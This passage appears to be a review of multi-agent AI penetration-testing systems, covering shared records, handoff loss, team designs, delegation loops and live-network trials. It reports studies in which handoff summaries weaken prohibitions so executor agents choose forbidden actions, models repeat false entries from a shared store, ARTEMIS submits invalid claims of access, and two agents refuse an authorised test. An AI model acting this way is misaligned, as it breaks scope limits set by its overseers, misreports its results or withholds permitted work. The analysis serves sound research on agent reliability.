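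Success on this measure requires obtaining only one asset in one of five attempts. He et al. warn that such all-or-nothing scores do not show why a system improved. Incalmo obtained every critical asset in only nine of the 40 networks, but its results were fairly consistent, since it succeeded in all five attempts in 28 networks.

Incalmo changed the available actions, how they were executed and how connections were handled, as well as memory, so the gap between 37 and 3 can't be attributed to memory alone. To separate these effects, Singer and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on ten of the networks with ten different models.

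| What the planner could use | Networks with at least one critical asset reached |
|---|---|
| Higher-level tasks, recorded state and attack paths | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Higher-level tasks only | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Recorded state, attack paths and 19 low-level actions | 0 of 10 with every model |

Recorded state helped when the planner could also use the higher-level tasks. Without those tasks, the planner never succeeded even with recorded state, although the 19 low-level actions mirrored what the task software used. A planner that knows where a password works still has to choose and combine many small steps correctly.

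The second row probably understates the value of the recorded state. Singer and colleagues hid the services from the planner, but the task software still used them to choose routes and hosts. The test therefore shows only how much the planner gained from consulting the record directly. A system in which no component had the record would probably have done worse.

Incalmo also provides little evidence about handoffs between language models, because its specialists were conventional programs. When Singer and colleagues replaced all five with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. These agents could use services such as the one that maintained connections, but had only ten interactions per task. When only the program that moves between hosts was replaced, the system succeeded on all three networks. The model could therefore do some of the specialist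 work, and the failures came from particular roles or from errors that accumulated across them.

Incalmo's planner sometimes did not use its own record. In many trials it obtained one asset and stopped, although a query would have revealed further paths. In one trial, Claude Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 external web servers twice, which wasted 35 minutes.

All three networks on which Incalmo failed required scans from both outside and inside the network. The planner didn't seem to account for the same scan giving different results from different places. A record that a host "has been scanned" therefore needs to include where the scan was run from.

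Some systems depend on their record so heavily that researchers can't remove it. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes Intentest, which organises all its work around a graph of tasks and findings, much as LuaN1ao uses its two graphs. Intentest succeeded on 88.2% of its benchmark, compared with 44.1% for VulnBot, which shares plain-text notes. Its developers argue that the graph explains the difference, but they call the evidence corroborating, not conclusive, because the two systems also differ in their tools and organisation.

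### False and outdated entries in shared state

The main objection to a shared record is that it spreads mistakes as easily as discoveries. If the exploitation agent forgets JUMP-01 and writes "svc-backup password invalid", every agent that reads the entry may abandon the file server. With separate contexts, the mistake might reach only the manager.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily agents treat such entries as true. Teams of six agents read invented source documents and proposed claims for a shared store, and various policies determined which claims entered it. The model running the agents then answered questions using only the store. The researchers repeated this with four models, including Claude Opus 5.

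When the store contained one false entry and no true entry to contradict it, the models repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests. When the store also contained a true entry, they gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and both answers in another 29%. The share of tests with only the false answer rose to 42% when the store contained three or more false entries and one true one.

Unlike these models, a penetration-testing agent can test many entries against the target. It could, for example, try the password again through JUMP-01. But an agent that trusts the record has no reason to try, and each check uses up one of a limited number of logins. Testing against the network also cannot correct a false scope entry, such as one that lists PAY-01 as permitted.

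Defenders of shared records reply that each entry can carry its evidence, source and expiry time, so that software or other agents can reject bad entries. Li, Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they compared policies for admitting claims. Models adopted false claims in 6% to 9% of tests under a policy that admitted a claim only if it had fresh support from an authoritative type of source and nothing contradicted it. The rate was 22% to 47% under the other policies that admitted enough for the models to answer.

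The policy also rejected more than half of the true claims, and with one model it rejected 87% of them. In a penetration test, a record this strict would bring back handoff loss. It might be better to keep unconfirmed passwords in the record and label them as such, although the study didn't test how agents would treat these labels.

A source label protects the record only if it is accurate. The strict policy kept out a false claim reworded from another false source when it was labeled as an ordinary web page, and no model adopted it. But models adopted such a copy in 70% of tests when it was labeled as an official register. Requiring two independent sources blocked word-for-word copies but usually let reworded ones through. Even with perfect information about which source had copied which, that rule admitted 95% of the false claims that had separate support.

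It therefore matters what fills in the evidence and source fields. If an agent mistakes an error page for a successful login and can also write "confirmed by login", the label makes the mistake more credible. Incalmo reduces this risk by having conventional software read the tool outputs and update the record, which keeps the planner's own conclusions out of it. In the office-network example, software could attach the saved login from 14:10 to the password and block the word "confirmed" on any entry without such a file.

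*PatchBoard* (2026) used text-based household tasks to test the effect of controlling what agents may write. It compared a plain shared store, a structured one, and one in which software checked every change against fixed rules. Agents succeeded most often with the checked store, so shared memory alone didn't account for the benefit. Such rules can reject an entry with a missing field or an invalid format, but they can't detect a factual error in a valid entry, such as a password expiry time of 03:00 when the correct time is 02:00.

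Software can easily enforce expiry times once someone has supplied them. A database could hide the svc-backup password after 02:00, or mark it as needing another check. If the company changes the password before then, the entry stays wrong until a login fails. One correction to the shared record can then reach every agent that rereads the entry before using it.

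## Experiments on handoffs and teamwork outside penetration testing

Penetration-testing experiments are slow and expensive, so they rarely change one thing at a time. On cheaper tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, researchers can keep the model, tools and budget the same and change only how the agents work together. They then need to justify applying the results to a live network.

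### Team designs on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides a single agent, they tried four topologies:

- Independent agents work on the task without communicating, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them.
- A central manager assigns work to the other agents over several rounds and combines what they return. The other agents never talk to each other.
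- Decentralised agents have no manager. Each reads all the others' messages in rounds of debate until they agree.
- The hybrid has a manager and also lets the other agents exchange some messages.

The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team did the same tasks.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Central manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
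| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting puzzles | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent on web research and 5.6% better on workplace tasks. On average across all benchmarks and topologies, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

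Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news, but the crafting puzzles, based on Minecraft, do not. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns. The central manager instead assigned one agent to find the recipe, which took no time, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

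A penetration test contains both kinds of work, because its tasks depend on each other much more after reconnaissance. A manager that assigned each step of the FS-02 login to a different agent would probably repeat the crafting team's mistake.

The command-line tasks are the most similar to penetration testing because agents work in a terminal and some tasks involve security. Success on these tasks fell from 34.4% to 27.8% with a central manager, but each design was run only 160 times, so chance could explain the difference.

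Kim and colleagues call the 45% threshold mentioned earlier their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The statistic that holds up under their strictest check shows only that tasks on which one agent does well are also easier for teams. The statistic for teams gaining less on such tasks doesn't hold up once the analysis allows for there being only six benchmarks. The threshold did match the results in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairings on the software-repair and command-line tasks, so it may still be a useful rough guide.

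#### What the overhead and error figures count

Kim and colleagues' published overhead figures match their formula when it is applied to the number of turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a central-manager team averaged 27.7, and (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 gives the 285% overhead they report for the team. The overhead was 58% for independent agents, 263% for decentralised agents and 515% for the hybrid.

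The researchers aimed to give every design the same total number of reasoning tokens, so an overhead of 285% would mean that the team spread the same amount of reasoning over nearly four times as many turns, not that it cost nearly four times as much. These figures therefore aren't comparable with the monetary overheads in David and Gervais's experiment.

The actual token use is uncertain. Kim and colleagues also report that the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as the central-manager team, although the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%). That ratio can't be right if both used the same number of tokens.

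The error-amplification figures also need care. Kim and colleagues give a factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a central manager. These factors come from an analysis of tokens in the traces and estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. For failed tasks, the corresponding factor is

A = E_team / E_single,

where E is the share of tasks that fail. Kim and colleagues put this at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates imply about 1.01 for the central manager. The larger trace factors also didn't predict success once the researchers had accounted for their other measures.

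Independent agents still had the lowest average success rate, 37.0%, because the aggregator let every mistake through. In David and Gervais's experiment, the independent team did best because the system kept whichever result it could validate. Together, the experiments suggest that independent agents work well on tasks where software can confirm a result, such as a working exploit, and poorly on other tasks.

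Agents also seemed to forget less with a central manager. They failed to use something already established in the run at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline. The tasks were short, however, so this result may not count against handoff loss in longer runs. Vangeli and colleagues' penetration-testing agents took more than 170 steps per attempt, which gives a manager far more information to lose. Coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were most common in the hybrid, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for the central manager.

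#### Managers with newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* compares coding agents on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without an instruction to use helpers. On two sets of ten long tasks, the helpers raised the cost by 52% to 186%. The success rate changed by at most two percentage points in three of the four comparisons and fell from 71.7% to 50.0% in the fourth.

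Many of the runs behind that drop ended without a submission. The main agent waited for its helpers before submitting its final result, and the software shut the helpers down when the wait exceeded ten minutes. A penetration-testing manager agent could lose a finding in the same way if it waited for a slow scan before writing its report.

The proposed system, two agents with a shared record and a task queue, did much better. On the command-line tasks, it succeeded 85% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 72% for a single agent, at an overhead of 52%. With Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 82%, and cost 12% less than the single agent. A team's overhead therefore depends a great deal on how its agents coordinate, even when the model is the same.

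### Equal limits on thinking

A team may do better than a single agent because it does more thinking. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tried to remove that advantage by giving a single agent and five team designs the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers.

They begin with an argument from information theory. Let C be everything in the single agent's context, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

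I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. If a single agent made perfect use of its context, it would therefore do at least as well as a team that works from messages. Real models overlook things, so a team can still win if its messages bring out what a single agent would miss.

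Each test question required the model to combine several facts without tools. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The sequential team divides the question into steps and passes messages from one step to the next. In the parallel-roles team, agents with different roles consider the whole question.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
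|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Teams did better than the single agent when capped at 100 tokens, but the models could hardly reason with so few. The single agent was ahead at 1,000 tokens, and the debating and parallel-roles teams had nearly caught up at 10,000. Agents didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. Under the 1,000-token cap, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used roughly 200 to 300 tokens, while a sequential team using the same model used about twice as many and still did worse.

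The reasoning traces also show how often agents wrote down the right answer but left it out of their final reply. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team did this on 23 (19%) of the 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly. The single agent did it on nine (13%) of the 72 questions that only the team answered correctly. So if a penetration-testing team loses a password, an auditor can't assume that a single agent would have kept it.

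Tran and Kiela then replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, and the sequential team clearly beat the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. Scanner output is more like the second case, because the important facts are intact but surrounded by other text. The experiment therefore gives little support to splitting a penetration test merely because its context is cluttered, though a long scan can add far more text than a few extra sentences.

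### How a prohibition becomes a suggestion

A team of agents can recognise a restriction and still break it later. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* studies how this happens in invented office tasks, each of which forbids an action until a condition is met. For example, an agent must not send a document outside the company until the security team approves it.

In the experiment, a reviewer reads the full record and identifies the restriction, and then another call to the model writes a handoff. An executor sees the goal and the handoff, but not the policy behind them, and chooses from a list of actions. The reviewer identified the restriction correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so the executor's mistakes can't be due to the reviewer missing it.

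The researchers divide a restriction into four facts: that the action must stop, what condition would lift it, who can lift it, and what to do in the meantime. They count a restriction as weakened if the handoff omits necessary parts of it or turns the order to stop into advice. The table shows most of the conditions they compared.

| Handoff | Restriction weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
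| Copies the restriction directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarises it but keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Puts a deadline first | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Cites a similar case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fits the restriction into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the action is low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Passes through several summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |

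Repeated summaries weakened almost every restriction, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because a vague handoff gives the executor no particular reason to go ahead, while one that presents approval as a minor detail implies that somebody has already decided.

The last column partly reflects the researchers' instructions to the executor, which were to trust the handoff and not let caveats stop it. An executor that ignored a softened restriction was therefore following them. Models also differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning did so in 58.3% of runs. The results show that handoffs can weaken a prohibition, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary team would violate one.

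The researchers also repaired 64 damaged handoffs and gave them to executors again. Without repair, the executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring all four facts reduced this to zero. In a similar test with new handoffs, adding only the statement that the action must stop cut the rate from 81.2% to zero, but adding only the missing condition lowered it only to 73.4%. An executor told that approval is missing may not infer that it has to wait.

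Another repair left the handoffs damaged but showed the executor the result of a permission lookup, which also reduced forbidden actions to zero. The next agent to receive the same handoff would need the lookup too, because its text was still damaged.

None of these tasks involved a network, so applying the results to the payroll server is an inference. Suppose the manager writes, "Check the remaining servers before the password changes at 02:00. Payroll is sensitive, so confirm with the client if necessary." The task now puts the deadline first and leaves the specialist to decide whether approval is needed. The specialist could read the whole message and still log in to PAY-01 without the client's approval.

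"PAY-01 is out of scope: no scanning, no login" is shorter and, judging by the repairs, much safer. The list of permitted targets suggested earlier for credentials could also cover scans. Software could then stop a specialist from accidentally scanning PAY-01 as part of a whole block of addresses.

### Sharing results and sharing intentions

Agents that share only finished work can still duplicate work in progress, so they also have to share what they are about to do.

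Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, describe a case of duplicated work in CORAL, an existing system in which parallel agents choose their own experiments and share notes. The agents were rewriting a library that reads XML files. Agent A improved the code, and Agent B started from the improved version. Both then chose the same feature to work on next. B submitted a nearly identical version two minutes after A and got the same score. B had checked the shared log only at the start of its session, before A's result appeared.

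Both agents noticed the duplication, then again picked the same next step. This time B posted a note claiming the work. But A had last listed the notes before B posted its claim, so it built the feature too. B then submitted its own version, which again got the same score. Within 13 minutes, the agents had built each of two features twice.

CORAL recorded both of B's submissions as improvements because it compared each with the version B had started from rather than with the team's best. A penetration-testing team could make the same mistake by counting a vulnerability twice when two agents report it.

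*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* describes a case in which a claim did prevent wasted work. Four agents were designing an optical device, and two began adjusting the same five dimensions. One had posted exactly which dimensions it would adjust, and the other saw that claim while importing a file, stopped its own search and returned to a different part of the design.

This was partly luck, since the second agent happened to import a file at the right moment. The system's task queue is more reliable because software gives each task to the first agent that claims it, much like the locks in Ehrlich and Blackman's system. In CORAL, B's note was only a request, and it had no effect on an agent that didn't read it.

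Zhang and colleagues' own system doesn't use claims. An Advisor reads a summary of all the results and gives each Worker a different experiment. When the researchers withheld the assignments, three Workers built the same feature at the same time in all three test runs on the XML task. Over the next 100 million tokens, progress fell by 53% to 84% on that task and by 11% to 46% on another. However, the Workers couldn't see each other's work, so the test compares assignments with no coordination at all rather than with claims.

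The Advisor accounted for less than 0.6% of the tokens and at most 2.3% of the cost, partly because it started each round with a short new context. Letting every Worker read the whole history and the others' current code, rather than just a short assignment, also slowed progress, by 17% and 43% in two comparisons on the second task. This supports the earlier suggestion that a manager give each agent its own part of the network, provided that the assignment still includes the scope limits and any credentials the agent needs.

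### Applying the results to a live target

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that software engineering suits agents unusually well because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. A penetration test gives similar feedback when an exploit works, much less when a scan finds nothing, and none when an agent logs in to a forbidden server.

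A weakened prohibition is therefore probably more dangerous in a penetration test. An office worker might notice an unapproved document before it goes out, but an agent could log in to PAY-01 in seconds. The problem may be less common, though, because some penetration-testing systems, such as CHAP, give each new agent the client's full instructions, while the experiment hid the original policy from the executor.

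Claims also matter more on a live target. In the CORAL case, both agents worked on separate copies of the code, so the duplicate only wasted tokens, but agents on a network share one target. A shared count of failed logins, suggested earlier as a safeguard against locked accounts, can still fail if two agents read it at the same time. Each may decide that one more failure is safe, and the two failures together lock the account. To prevent this, each agent has to reserve its next attempt before making it.

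A lockout can then produce false evidence, because the correct password stops working and the next agent may record it as invalid. Kim and colleagues tentatively found that overlapping work helps larger teams catch errors, but lockouts make this less likely to hold, at least for actions that change the target.

The speed gains from parallel work may shrink too. Several agents scanning at once produce more traffic than one, which could raise an alarm and lead a defender to block them. None of these experiments included a defender, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would matter most when the client wants to test whether its staff can detect an attack, and less when the staff know what to expect.

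The case for a single agent is weaker in phases of a penetration test where the agent has only partial information. Tran and Kiela's inequality assumes that the single agent already has all the information a team would use to write its messages. On a large network, agents have to find that information, and a second agent can bring back facts that the first hasn't had time to collect. The single agent's advantage is more likely to hold once the facts are together in one context, for example when it has to work out which server a password belongs to.

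The heavy losses on crafting puzzles may also be smaller in a penetration test, since a reconnaissance agent can discover things that the other agents can't see. But this also makes a bad handoff more serious, because if only one agent has read the backup script on WS-11, no other agent can correct an inaccurate summary of it.

Finally, stored results go out of date sooner on a network than in a software project. The Advisor in Zhang and colleagues' system plans each round from earlier scores, which stay valid because a saved program doesn't change. An Advisor that planned from an earlier successful login would have to check whether the password had expired.

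## Reports from live networks and from practitioners

Practice targets rarely include ageing machines, unrelated services or people who depend on the network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) evaluates ten professional testers and several AI systems on a university computer science network that had all three. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (blocks of addresses).

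Six of the AI entries were existing agents: Codex, Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo, and a single agent called CyAgent, entered twice with different models. Lin and colleagues also built their own multi-agent system, ARTEMIS, and ran it in two configurations.

### How ARTEMIS divides and checks its work

ARTEMIS first writes a long, nested to-do list, which helps its supervisor stay on course without keeping the whole plan in context. The supervisor starts sub-agents as needed. Up to eight ran at once, with an average of just under three. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions, suggests tools for the task, and is meant to keep the sub-agent within scope.

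The supervisor can read a sub-agent's log, ask it follow-up questions or shut it down. If a sub-agent in the office-network example reported only that it had found a working password, the supervisor could ask which account the password was for. D-CIPHER's Planner can't ask follow-up questions like this.

Agents often stop long before their time runs out. On the university network, Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. When ARTEMIS's supervisor stops early, software summarises the session, clears the context and starts a new session from the summary. The supervisor can also consult its notes and task list. Each restart is a handoff, but Lin and colleagues don't measure how much information it loses.

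Before ARTEMIS submits a finding, a triager agent checks that it is plausible, within scope and not a duplicate. It then tries to reproduce the vulnerability and rates its severity. If a check fails, the triager sends the finding back to the supervisor with an explanation.

### Second place and seventh place

The table shows the best professional and the AI entries that submitted findings. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled, so these three submitted no findings.

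| Entry | Rank among 15 | Submitted | Valid | Score | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | not reported |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | not reported |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | not reported |

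The score is based on severity and technical difficulty as well as the number of findings. The better version of ARTEMIS would have come third on the number of valid findings alone, behind two professionals with 13 each.

The version of Lin and colleagues' system that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 for a professional. Their abstract reports the second place alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of the version that came seventh. Assuming steady spending over the ten hours that counted towards the ranking, the second-place version cost about $66 per valid finding and the seventh-place version about $30.

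ARTEMIS did better than Codex with the same model, which Lin and colleagues attribute to ARTEMIS's design. However, the ranking counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work and less than 20 minutes of Codex's. Much of the advantage may therefore come from restarting an agent when it stops, which a designer could also do with a single agent. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

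The researchers ran each configuration only once, with models from 2025. In an appendix, they describe how one of the best professionals worked on this network and report that they designed a second version of the system based on that analysis. If the ranked runs used that version, ARTEMIS had the benefit of a competitor's experience on the same targets.

### False logins, a duplicate and an early exit

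Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 (97%) were valid, compared with 15 of ARTEMIS's 22 (68%). All seven of ARTEMIS's rejected submissions had passed the triager. One repeated, in slightly different terms, ARTEMIS's earlier report of shared folders that anyone could read.

Three of the other six claimed access: one through a default password, one to a database, and one to several systems with reused credentials. Lin and colleagues don't explain each rejection, but they describe one kind of mistake ARTEMIS made. It tried a default password on a website and received a response code that normally means success, but the website had sent it back to the login page. A triager that repeated the test would get the same code, so it would need different evidence, such as a page that only a logged-in user can see.

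The remaining three reports concerned Streamlit, a tool for building small data websites. The published list hides the addresses, so it is unclear whether they describe the same site. The triager accepted all three, which gave the supervisor no reason to stop sending similar reports.

ARTEMIS also tended to submit a finding and move on when it should have looked further. Eight of the ten professionals discovered that anyone could control a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that gives remote access to a computer through a web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page, looked up known problems with the device, and reported minor misconfigurations, but missed the open remote access. The better professionals were more likely to use a first finding to get further into a system.

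Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS had missed vulnerabilities because it lacked the skill to find them. They asked the GPT-5 version to look for four of the missed vulnerabilities, with hints at five levels of detail. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, two at each of the next two levels, none at the fourth, and one at the fifth, which gave only the name of the machine. Since it found every vulnerability at least once, they conclude that its main difficulty was recognising what to look for.

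A hint resembles a good task description from a manager, so this is some evidence for writing detailed descriptions. But the vulnerability that ARTEMIS found from the machine's name alone was the one it missed with the most detailed hint, and it had only one attempt at each level of hint.

Delegation also kept ARTEMIS from losing a lead. One of the top professionals noticed a server holding the university's user directory, made a note to investigate it later, and never went back. ARTEMIS, which usually starts a sub-agent as soon as a scan finds something interesting, exploited the same kind of server immediately.

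No agent went out of scope, which is encouraging because a summary can easily weaken a prohibition, but a researcher watched every run and could stop it. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial can't show whether several agents scanning at once would have raised an alarm and lost their access.

### Two developers' accounts

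The security company Rapid7 and Black Lantern Security, whose staff carry out authorised attacks, have each described their own multi-agent system. Neither account includes a controlled comparison, so neither can establish how much the developers' design changes helped. The accounts are useful mainly for the problems that led to those changes.

Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes a system with an orchestrator that assigns work but does no testing. Early on, the team found that giving an agent the entire scope produced shallow, scattered results. It now divides the scope into parts, such as single components or features, and takes each part through reconnaissance, code review, testing and reporting. The orchestrator records which parts are finished, in progress or waiting.

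This should reduce duplicated scanning and make it harder to forget a part of the target. It also means that information may have to pass between parts. In the office-network example, the backup script on WS-11 contains a password that works on FS-02. If those machines belong to different parts, the password has to get from one part to the other. Rapid7 mentions combining results across parts but does not explain how the system does it.

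The work doesn't have to proceed in a fixed order. If code review reveals a new page on a website, the orchestrator can send that part of the site back to reconnaissance, which was difficult with VulnBot's three fixed phases. The system checks that each action is within the authorised scope before running it, and a person approves every test on a running target. That person would probably notice an agent repeating itself or approaching a forbidden server, so a good record under these conditions would be weak evidence of how the agents would behave alone.

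Rapid7 reports exceptional results from running the system with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and takes them as validation of the architecture. It gives no figures. It also doesn't compare the results with those of Mythos running outside the architecture, so the model could account for most of them.

Black Lantern Security developed red-run, an open-source system that runs on Claude Code. In the earlier design, an operator who saw a sub-agent going wrong could kill it, which lost its accumulated context, or wait for it to finish. Version 2.0 replaces the sub-agents with persistent "teammates", which keep their contexts for the whole test. The operator can interrupt and redirect any teammate.

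The agents share a database, but only one of them, the state manager, may write to it. Black Lantern Security's *Engagement State* explains that this agent can recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same flaw, which an ordinary database rule would miss. The database records where agents have tried each credential and whether it worked. It also lists failed techniques and why they failed.

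This design would preserve much of what the one-line summary lost in the office-network example, including the two refused logins. But the documentation lists no field for a credential's expiry time, so the 02:00 deadline might still be lost. The state manager could also mistakenly merge two different flaws, which would hide one of them from every agent that relies on the database.

A reply below the announcement, apparently from red-run's developer, describes a handoff failure in the new version. Black Lantern Security's teammate agents can message each other, but a busy teammate doesn't check for messages until it finishes its turn, which can take a long time, so it often misses research results and related findings. For now, a person interrupts the teammate so that it reads its messages.

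The message giving the route through JUMP-01 had arrived, but the receiving agent hadn't yet seen it. An auditor could easily misread this failure as the agent ignoring the message, because the trace would show that one agent sent the route and another later failed to use it.

The developer tries to keep each task under 200,000 tokens and treats any loss of context as a sign that the task is too large. Testing a whole machine takes from a few hundred thousand to about two million tokens. These figures come from single-target practice challenges, mostly Hack The Box machines, because the developer had not yet moved on to larger tests.

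According to Black Lantern Security, red-run controls its agents' behaviour through layers of instructions rather than code, although it keeps tools that need administrator rights in separate containers. An agent that stops following an instruction does little harm on a practice machine, but on a client's network the payroll exclusion would need the kind of software check suggested earlier.

### Loops recorded in release notes

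There is little evidence on delegation loops in penetration-testing software. The clearest records come from vxcontrol's *PentAGI*, an open-source system in which a primary agent delegates to specialists such as a penetration tester, a programmer and a searcher. The 2026 release notes for PentAGI 2.0 describe two kinds of endless repetition and the changes that now stop them.

In one system, the main agent could call the same tool repeatedly. It now receives a suggestion to try something else after three identical calls in a row, and the run ends with an error after seven. A separate cap of 100 iterations limits repetition that isn't identical.

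The other involved the Reflector, an agent that steps in when another agent fails to produce a usable tool call. The Reflector could trigger itself endlessly. The developers fixed this by moving the retry check to the point where the Reflector starts, so that every new call has to pass it. This change is consistent with Hou and colleagues' general rule that a limit has to cover the path that repeats.

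Only the Reflector's loop resembles a delegation loop, but it involved a single agent calling itself. The notes don't include how often either problem occurred during a test or how much money it wasted. The rule about identical calls wouldn't catch the file-server loop described earlier, in which two agents return a task to each other in slightly different words.

Outside penetration testing, Hou and colleagues cite a user's report that turning on delegation in CrewAI, a general agent framework, led to an infinite loop. Of the 68 unbounded loops they confirmed in code, five involved feedback through delegation, evaluators or the software that runs the agents. They judged from the code, without billing data, that 65 of the 68 could run up costs.

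The PentAGI notes also record a form of handoff loss. The system sometimes summarised text it had already summarised, which made the summaries worse in long runs with many finished phases, much as in Liu's text games. PentAGI's developers fixed the fault but don't say which details it removed.

### How limits end useful work

Developers limit agents' depth, rounds, time or budget, and each limit can stop an agent that is making progress.

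A depth limit restricts branching delegation, but it can also leave an agent at the lowest level without help. If the exploitation agent needs a route to FS-02, it can't ask a reconnaissance agent to find one. It has to report the problem to the manager, which may not identify what is missing.

PentAGI allows its main agents and some specialists up to 100 tool calls each, and agents with narrower jobs, such as searching, up to 20. As an agent approaches its limit, the Reflector guides it to finish properly, because an agent that just stopped might leave a working login session that nobody else knew about. But some attacks take longer. In Peng and colleagues' audit, the sub-agent framework needed 801 calls for one success.

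The same limit can be too generous for a team because it applies anew each time an agent starts. In the extreme case, a primary agent could use all 100 of its calls to start specialists, which could then make 100 calls each, or another 10,000 in total.

In an earlier version of PentAGI, when a delegated task ran out of time, the system also killed any commands the specialist agent had left running in the background, such as a long scan. These commands can now run until their own time limit, but if the next agent isn't told that a scan is still running, it may start the same scan again.

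A budget limit covers every kind of repetition if the software counts all the agents' spending together. CAI's sample settings, published by Alias Robotics, include a price limit of $1 and no limit on interactions. At the hourly rate of ARTEMIS's cheaper version, a dollar would last a little over three minutes. Users can raise the limit during a session, according to Alias Robotics, but somebody has to be there to decide whether the agents are close to a result or stuck.

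A budget also doesn't prioritize the most important work. If two agents spend it on duplicate scans, the test may end before any agent tries the file server. With Rapid7's division of scope, a developer could give each part its own budget so that a loop in one part wouldn't use up the money for the rest.

PentAGI offers a more selective option. After five identical tool calls or ten calls in total, an adviser reviews the agent's progress and may suggest another approach. vxcontrol estimates that this doubles or triples both run time and token use. It also reports results twice as good with Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, and recommends the option mainly for models of that size. A simple cap adds almost no overhead but doesn't distinguish a loop from a long attack.

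### Failures that go unreported

Field trials can reveal problems that a benchmark's designers didn't think to include. Incalmo had done well on its developers' practice networks but stalled during early reconnaissance at the university. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid task structure, although Incalmo also received only the list of targets, not the full instructions that most of the other agents had. Unexpected conditions on the live network could also favour agents. ARTEMIS broke into an old server from the command line, while the professionals gave up because their browsers refused to load its web page.

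Unlike a benchmark, however, a live network has no list of known vulnerabilities to check against, so nobody knows how many the university had. Most of those that the professionals found appeared in only one or two people's reports, so there were probably others that everyone missed. An auditor can't search a team's trace for the handoff that lost a vulnerability if nobody knows the vulnerability exists.

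Developers also choose what to publish. Rapid7, which sells a red-teaming service, gives no failure counts in its account. To settle a licensing matter, PentAGI's developers replaced the project's history from before 29 March 2026 with a single entry, so readers can no longer trace individual fixes from that period.

These gaps probably make agent teams look more reliable than they are, and they hide some failures more than others. A delegation loop raises the bill and keeps a run from finishing, so somebody is likely to notice it, fix it and mention it in the release notes. If a summary leaves out a password, the team may finish and report that it found no way into the server, which gives the client no reason to complain and the developer no sign of a bug to fix. Handoff losses could therefore be much more common than loops in real tests and still appear less often in public records.
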